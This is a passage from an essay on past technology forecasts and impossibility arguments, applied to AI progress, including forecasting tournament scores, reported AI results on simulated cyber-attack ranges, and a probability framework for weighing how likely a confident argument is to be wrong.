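lift ∝ (speed)² × wing area

A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so it has to fly about 41% faster to stay up. This is correct, and it is one reason large aeroplanes need long runways. But it doesn't show that the smallest machine able to carry a person is too heavy to fly. Newcomb's example was a plane ten feet square, which he thought would need a speed of up to a few hundred feet per second. The Wrights used about five times as much wing area and flew at roughly 45 feet per second.

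In his essay, Newcomb wondered whether flight might be like squaring the circle, but he allowed that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents. His boldest claim, which Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes, was that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. The word "known" limits the claim to machines that need no new physics, and Harry Atwood refuted it in 1911 by flying such a machine from St. Louis to New York.

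### Rutherford and nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed research on splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. *Nature*'s report of his talk, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes a warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine".

Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on the version of his remark. He was right if he was speaking only of what was known at the time and "the means at present at our disposal", but wrong if he said physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

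Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing particles at them. A hit could release more energy than the particle carried, but nearly all the particles missed. The process therefore used far more energy than it produced, and no power station works this way even now.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of another way. If a nucleus splits when it absorbs one neutron and releases two, and each of these splits another nucleus, the number of nuclei splitting doubles at every step. About 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. The reaction supplies its own neutrons, so nobody has to aim particles at the nuclei.

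Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. Few of his colleagues were interested. Even after uranium fission was discovered at the end of 1938, Enrico Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, and when pressed for a number he said 10 per cent. Fermi then led the team that produced the first chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates it to 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea.

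### Bets that doubters won

Bets against power from nuclear fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, have fared better. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades". Anyone who bet against fusion power stations by 1975 would have won, as would anyone who made the same bet for 2000 or 2025. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet using 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly 100 times what the pellet released. Fusion powers the sun, so it is physically possible, and the doubters only had to expect that keeping the fuel hot and dense enough would stay difficult.

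Some early predictions about AI underestimated the engineering difficulty. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man could do. In 1985 no machine could do the job of a nurse, a plumber or a novelist. Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40.

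In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He beat the best program of the day in 1978 and collected his winnings. In 1989 he lost to a later program, Deep Thought. That loss is consistent with his bet, because he had never claimed that it was impossible for a computer to beat him.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised", and Britain ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities.

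Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a program looks further ahead. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering

35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵

sequences. Programmers already knew a method, alpha-beta pruning, that skips lines of play a sensible opponent would never allow. At best it reduces the number to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million. In Go, with about 250 moves per position, the same method still leaves two trillion.

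John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that researchers had known about the problem from the start and that much of their work aimed to control it. That was true, but they hadn't yet succeeded outside small, artificial problems. Lighthill's pessimism was largely right about the methods of 1973 and about the next two decades.

The argument from combinatorial explosion was a poor guide to what computers would eventually do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that had learned from examples and practice games which moves were worth considering. If a program considers only five moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 10 million sequences. AlphaGo bypassed the combinatorial explosion by ignoring nearly all possible sequences, but nobody has solved it, since the number of possible sequences in Go is as large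 as ever.

### What studies of forecasts have found

Famous bets are as unrepresentative as famous impossibility claims. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a more systematic approach, collecting 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and to dates that had already passed without human-level AI being built. These findings were a good reason to distrust anyone's date for human-level AI, whether early or late, but they didn't show how well people forecast smaller steps.

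Later studies asked for probabilities on questions with a deadline. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for several AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% a year later, but it was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still underestimated progress.

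A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. These are the average probabilities that people gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
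|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are less independent than they look, because the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them. The forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how much long-run risk people saw.

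The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, held from 20 April to 11 May. METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80% then stood at an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, most likely around 2050. Underestimating progress over a few months doesn't prove that this date is too late, since the remaining obstacles could be harder than those that benchmarks measure.

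People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Early in 2025 they forecast where things would stand at the end of the year:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
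| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about software and expected more public concern than there was. Their largest benchmark error was underestimating scores on hacking, a dangerous capability. Some had assumed the tasks were very hard without checking how fast scores were rising, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

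Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months. He includes his own errors, such as a forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Like most forecasters, he expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and they have been right.

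### Forecasts about mathematics

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical forecast for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. When over 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, the median forecast was later, at about 2054, according to Todd. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

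Mowshowitz records that a week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and that as late as July they had expected it in the 2040s. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A median of 2035 means that 2035 or sooner is as likely as later, so a careful forecaster with that median might still have given 2026 a few per cent. One early success wouldn't show that the forecast was bad, but this one counts for more because forecasters had been underestimating AI's progress in mathematics since 2021.

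People can also underestimate how hard a problem is. After the Riemann proof, the price on a betting market implied a more than 50% chance that somebody would settle whether P = NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports two predictions of when AI will match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expects it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expects one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found AI systems had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test. On another test, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be due to chance, although four of the professionals outscored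 every individual system (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Cowen's range looks much closer than Silver's, although AI may not yet match the top forecasters.

### Walls, robotaxis and radiologists

Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that making neural networks larger would not produce reliable reasoning, and said that "we may already be running into scaling limits". Language models have improved enormously since then, so the title was wrong as a forecast of stagnation. But Marcus gave no date or measure, and "may" allows for either outcome. He also recommended combining neural networks with software that manipulates symbols by exact rules. The Riemann proof used both, since Lean checked what Claude wrote, so Marcus can argue that developers made progress partly by doing what he recommended.

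Marcus has also made much clearer bets. Later in 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach AGI by 2029, and proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Marcus would lose if AI passed three of the five. After 2026, AI looks likely to pass the proof test but much less likely to pass the kitchen test.

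AI enthusiasts have also predicted many advances too early. In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year. Tesla had none in 2020. That October, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, but only in a small area that it had mapped in detail. Doubters were right that Tesla would not have a million robotaxis by then, but any who had bet that no car would carry the public without a driver were wrong.

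Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years AI would read scans better than they did, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Part of his mistake was treating scan reading as the whole job, when radiologists also decide which scans to take, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors.

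AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's forecast as a miss. It also lists Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by then. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. But the site picks the loudest claims, which tend to be the boldest, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to forecasts by AI researchers in general.

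### What makes a bet scoreable

Levy's bet was easy to settle because it specified a task, a standard, a deadline and an opponent. A bet that leaves out any of these is harder to lose. The word "practicable" left Newcomb some room to dispute the result in 1903, and a doubter today can use "real reasoning" or "true intelligence" in the same way, by raising the standard each time a system meets it.

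Predictions about the distant future are also hard to check. The Alignment Forum quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as doubting that AGI will arrive "in the next couple of centuries". He could be right, but nobody now alive will be able to confirm it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes questions that resolve in six to 24 months, so that forecasters build up a record before anyone relies on their views about AGI. That record will help only if people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones, which nobody has yet shown for AI.

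Vague bets also survive because people easily confuse a missed deadline with a failed idea. Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion came true in 1997, about 30 years late, so it can be described as a blunder or as an early statement of something true. The forecast was wrong because it included a deadline. If he had left the deadline out, the forecast would have looked foolish until 1997, but people would now consider it far-sighted.

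### When a difficulty gives way

Being right about a difficulty is not enough to win a bet, because engineers may find a way round it. These are the main difficulties from the older cases, along with Bar-Hillel's objection to machine translation:

| Difficulty | What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a pilot with known materials and engines (Newcomb, 1903) | Solved | 2 months |
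| Hitting enough nuclei to produce energy (Rutherford, 1933) | Bypassed with a chain reaction | 9 years |
| Writing down everything a translator knows (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Bypassed by learning from text | About 50 years |
| Searching too many possibilities, in Go (Lighthill, 1973) | Bypassed by learning which moves to consider | 43 years |
| Producing more power from fusion than the plant uses (1950s) | Not yet solved | Over 70 years so far |

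Engineers bypassed the obstacle in three of the five cases and solved it in one. Five famous cases are not enough to establish how often that happens. Rutherford, Bar-Hillel and Lighthill each described a real obstacle, but nobody could have told from the descriptions whether it would last nine years or fifty. Szilard thought of the chain reaction within days of Rutherford's speech.

A bypass can also leave part of the original difficulty in place. AlphaGo played well by ignoring almost every possible move, so it could be unprepared for a strong move that its networks rated as unlikely. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol played a move that AlphaGo had assigned a probability of about one in 10,000. He won that game but lost the other four.

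## How much weight each kind of argument deserves

An argument that AI will never do something is reassuring only if that something is what people fear. Lucas, Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues, and Dettmers all argue that machines will not match people's general abilities. Even if they are all right, networks are no safer from AI hackers. So it makes sense to check whether an argument's conclusion would rule out the danger before asking how likely the argument is to be right.

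### Zero Energy

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take people about 20 hours. AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network has stronger security controls, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in.

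Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports how three OpenAI models did without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

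AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. But switching off safeguards doesn't give a model skills it lacked. The lack of defenders and the head start are better reasons to think the test overstates what the models can do.

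None of this depends on whether the models are AGI, which philosophers were still disputing earlier in the year. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking doesn't mention AGI. It covers the discovery of unknown flaws, and also the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the threshold. A model like that might still be unable to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, so Marcus could win his bet against AGI even if capable AI hackers were widespread.

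### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an argument does cover the danger and concludes that it is impossible. Ord and colleagues explain why a reader shouldn't simply adopt that conclusion. Let X be the event in question and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound and P(X | ¬A) is the probability of X if it isn't. An expert's calculation supplies only P(X | A). The reader has to add the chance that the expert has made a mistake.

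Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of the total risk.

A claim of impossibility is the special case in which P(X | A) is zero. Let X be the event that an AI system gains a particular dangerous capability within ten years. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in an argument that this is impossible, and would give it a 50% chance if the argument failed. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula works:

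P(X) = 0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

So someone who finds a proof of impossibility quite convincing should still expect the capability with a probability of 10%. Other inputs give other answers:

| Confidence in the argument | If X has a 10% chance without it | If 50% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Ord and colleagues split confidence in an argument into confidence in its theory, its model and its calculations. For an argument that starts from a theorem, a reader might be 99.9% sure of the background theory, 81% sure that the model fits real AI systems, and 99% sure of the derivation, which gives 80% when multiplied. If a computer checked every line of the derivation, the total would rise only to 81%. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the model fits real AI systems, so that is the part worth examining. For the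 Ingenia theorem, 81% confidence in that fit would be far too high, because nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases.

The zero in the calculation also depends on what the argument covers. Suppose a sound argument rules out AGI but leaves a 40% chance of an AI that can break into defended networks. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of such an AI is

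0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.42

which is hardly different from the 50% that the reader would have given without the argument.

Refuting an argument doesn't make the capability certain, as Fodor's flying pigs illustrate. The probability of the capability given that the argument is wrong, P(X | ¬A), still has to be estimated from other evidence, such as test results and trends.

### Bets over time

An engineering bet leaves some chance that the capability will arrive, even if the reasoning behind the bet is good. Suppose a sceptic thinks a capability is possible but very hard to build, and gives it a 3% chance of arriving in any one year. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, and within 50 years it is about 78%. In the impossibility example, though, the chance can never rise above 20%, because the reader is 80% sure the capability will never come.

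The possibility of a mistake matters much less for this bet. If the reader is 80% sure of the sceptic's 3% figure and would otherwise give X a 50% chance, the estimate rises from 26% to 31%. Ord and colleagues point out that their correction makes a large relative difference only when the original estimate is very low.

A constant 3% is an assumption. If the yearly chance started at 3% and doubled every year, the capability would have a 68% chance of arriving within five years. Someone who bets against a capability therefore has to consider whether the resources and skill that go into building it are growing, as they clearly are for software and hacking.

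### What new evidence should do

Imagine an event E, such as a model passing a test that a sceptic expected it to fail. Suppose E has a probability of 0.05 if the argument is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. (The first figure is above zero because a test can mislead, for instance through leaked answers or a setup error.) Bayes' rule gives the reader's new confidence in the argument:

P(A | E) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.29

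One surprise, E, has reduced confidence from 80% to 29%. This raises the chance of X from 10% to about 36%, even if E has no other bearing on X.

If the model fails the test instead, confidence in the argument rises only to 88%, and the chance of X falls to about 6%. A failure is weaker evidence because it was fairly likely whether or not the argument is sound.

An event that is equally likely whether or not an argument is sound shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the argument. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be such an event for Lucas's argument, which never implied that a machine couldn't find one. A sceptic can protect an argument by saying, after each success, that the argument allowed for it. But that raises P(E | A), the probability of the success E if the argument A is sound, and if E is a dangerous capability, the argument no longer offers reassurance about it.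 Bender and Koller's way of explaining away good translation has this drawback.

### Several arguments at once

Readers may feel that many separate arguments against dangerous AI add up to a strong case, even if each has weaknesses. If two arguments are independent and each has a 0.8 chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Suppose two independent arguments against X each have a 20% chance of failing, and X has a 50% chance of happening if both fail. The probability of X is then 2%. But if both arguments depend on the same doubtful premise, they may fail together, and the chance that both fail may still be 20%. In that case, the second argument adds nothing, and the probability of X is 10%, the same as with the first argument alone.

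The arguments by Lucas, by Landgrebe and Smith, and by van Rooij and colleagues all need a further premise to be reasons not to worry about dangerous capabilities: that a dangerous AI would have to match the human mind. All three fail as such reasons if that premise is false, so they are less independent than their very different mathematics makes them look.

The safety debate about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, shows the value of having arguments that back each other up. Critics worried that the collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider could make black holes in the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN reported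 in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether they would.

In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined several arguments, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues consider this combination much stronger. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes should decay. If black holes didn't decay, they should at least keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. And if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

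People who want the same answer can make the same mistake. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, and that a CERN theorist who had worked on one of the reports called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". This is a reason to give extra weight to outsiders' checks, though it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. For AI, such checks include tests by organisations that neither sell the models nor have staked their reputations on the models failing.

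### A forecast of less than 0.1%

In late 2025 a sceptic on an online forum put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, and suspected that even 0.01% might be too high. The sceptic held that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little data, which current AI can't do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. By the sceptic's generous estimate, a human professional needs 23 years, so people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast.

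The sceptic gave five reasons why more computing power and data wouldn't close this gap:

- Further scaling would take far too much electricity and too many data centres.
- Models can't learn from video nearly as well as from text.
- Many skills, such as psychotherapy, have left hardly any recordings to learn from.
- Real situations change faster than a slow learner can adapt.
- Models generalise poorly even when they have plenty of data.

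The sceptic called some of these obstacles physically, technologically or practically impossible to overcome in time. But none of the solutions would violate a law of nature, and the sceptic expected people to find them eventually. The forecast is therefore a bet about engineering, though the sceptic was as confident in it as if it had been proved.

Very small probabilities can be reasonable. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, which people understand well enough to calculate odds of less than one in a million. Nobody has a comparable model of AI research. If AGI would otherwise have a 50% chance, someone relying on a single argument against it would have to be at least 99.8% sure that the argument is sound to justify lowering that chance to 0.1%.

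One could also get a figure like this by multiplying obstacles. If developers have a 25% chance of overcoming each of the five by 2032, and the five are independent, the chance of overcoming them all is

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. But the obstacles are clearly related. A method that learned from far fewer examples would reduce the need for data and electricity and would also help with changing situations. If overcoming the first obstacle has a 25% chance and then makes each of the others 80% likely to fall, the total is about 10%, a hundred times as much. So the forecast depends heavily on whether the obstacles are separate, and the sceptic gave no reason to think that they are.

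The sceptic defended the figure by pointing out that experts and superforecasters typically expect AGI after 2045. But a median date of 2045 still allows a substantial chance of AGI much earlier. If the yearly chance were constant from the end of 2025, a 50% chance by the end of 2045 would imply about 22% by the end of 2032. AGI may well be less likely in the early years, but even a tenth of that 22% is over 2%, more than 20 times the sceptic's limit.

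The sceptic also wrote that nobody knows how long the missing research will take, which is hard to reconcile with being 99.9% sure it will take more than seven years. A record of similar forecasts could help, but it would have to be long, since someone who gives 1,000 different events a 0.1% chance should see about one of them happen.

Newer evidence also counts against the forecast. The sceptic took language models' failure to produce a single correct new idea in any academic field as a sign that they generalise very weakly, but in 2026 they produced many in mathematics. The point about slow learning has held up better, because proving a theorem doesn't require learning a new skill from a few examples. Someone who finds that point convincing could reasonably put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 5%, using the sceptic's demanding definition. Even if the chance were 0.1%, we could infer little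 from it about hacking, because AI systems already hack well without learning as people do.

### Objections to the formula

The inputs to the formula are guesses, so the answer is too. But a reader who accepts "impossible" at face value is also guessing, by setting P(A) to 1. The formula is most useful in reverse, to work out what someone would have to believe to reach a given conclusion. Few people who say that dangerous AI is impossible would also claim to be 99.8% certain that their argument is sound.

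No argument is certain, but the formula doesn't make every fear serious, because P(X | ¬A) needs some evidence of its own. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Similarly, if somebody found a mistake in one argument against perpetual motion machines, such machines would remain extremely improbable, because many other observations support the conservation of energy. By contrast, if Landgrebe and Smith's argument fails, the direct evidence of growing AI capabilities is still a reason to take the danger seriously.

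Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the combined estimate is about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula works equally well against confident arguments *for* AI risk. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and a reader thinks it has a 60% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the chance at 5%. The result is

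0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.61

which is still alarming but far from 99%. Arguments for catastrophe also need more steps than arguments for capability. Somebody has to use the capability for harm, or the system has to act harmfully by itself, and the defences have to fail. Each step has its own linking premises, which deserve as much suspicion as the sceptics'.

### Who has to prove what

Some sceptics would reply that the burden of proof lies with those who predict danger. Van Rooij and colleagues make demands of this kind, as does Thorstad, and these demands are fair against claims of certainty. But a burden of proof only determines what people should do while a question is open. If neither side has proved its case, that doesn't show the danger is improbable, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant probably didn't do it.

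Courts place the burden differently from case to case. Johnson cites a 1980 US decision that let a regulator make cautious assumptions about cancer-causing substances and risk giving too much protection rather than too little. This is one form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should be cautious when a risk is uncertain. In a 1946 case about coal mining under a railway, another US court wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

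Nobody could follow that last rule literally, since even driving to work gambles with human life. The precautionary principle has a similar weakness when both options carry risks. Delaying a powerful AI model could prevent attacks, but it could also delay the discovery of flaws that defenders need to fix. The principle is most useful when one option is much worse or much harder to reverse than the other.

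### High stakes and costly precautions

The size of the possible loss determines whether a small probability matters. Ord and colleagues show this with the collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason for such confidence, so they wanted further analysis before the collider started.

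With smaller losses, one can compare costs directly. Suppose a dangerous capability would cause $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution would prevent half of it. If the capability has a 10% chance of arriving, the precaution is worth up to $50 billion. At 0.1%, it is worth up to $500 million. Someone who accepts the first figure and someone who accepts the second should both support a precaution that costs $100 million, such as a large programme of testing, and both should reject one that costs $100 billion. They disagree only about what lies in between. (Sums like this leave out whatever money can't replace, and a loss that ended humanity would need a different calculation.)

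When precautions are expensive, it can pay to find out more before choosing. Suppose the precaution costs $80 billion. At a 10% chance of the capability, it isn't worth buying. Now suppose developers could first run the test described earlier, whose result would move the chance to either 36% or 6%. After a pass the precaution would be worth about $179 billion, and after a failure about $29 billion, so people should buy it only after a pass. A pass has a 14% chance, which makes the test itself worth

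0.14 × ($179 billion − $80 billion) ≈ $14 billion

A simulated network with people defending it would be a test of this kind for hacking, and would cost a tiny fraction of that.
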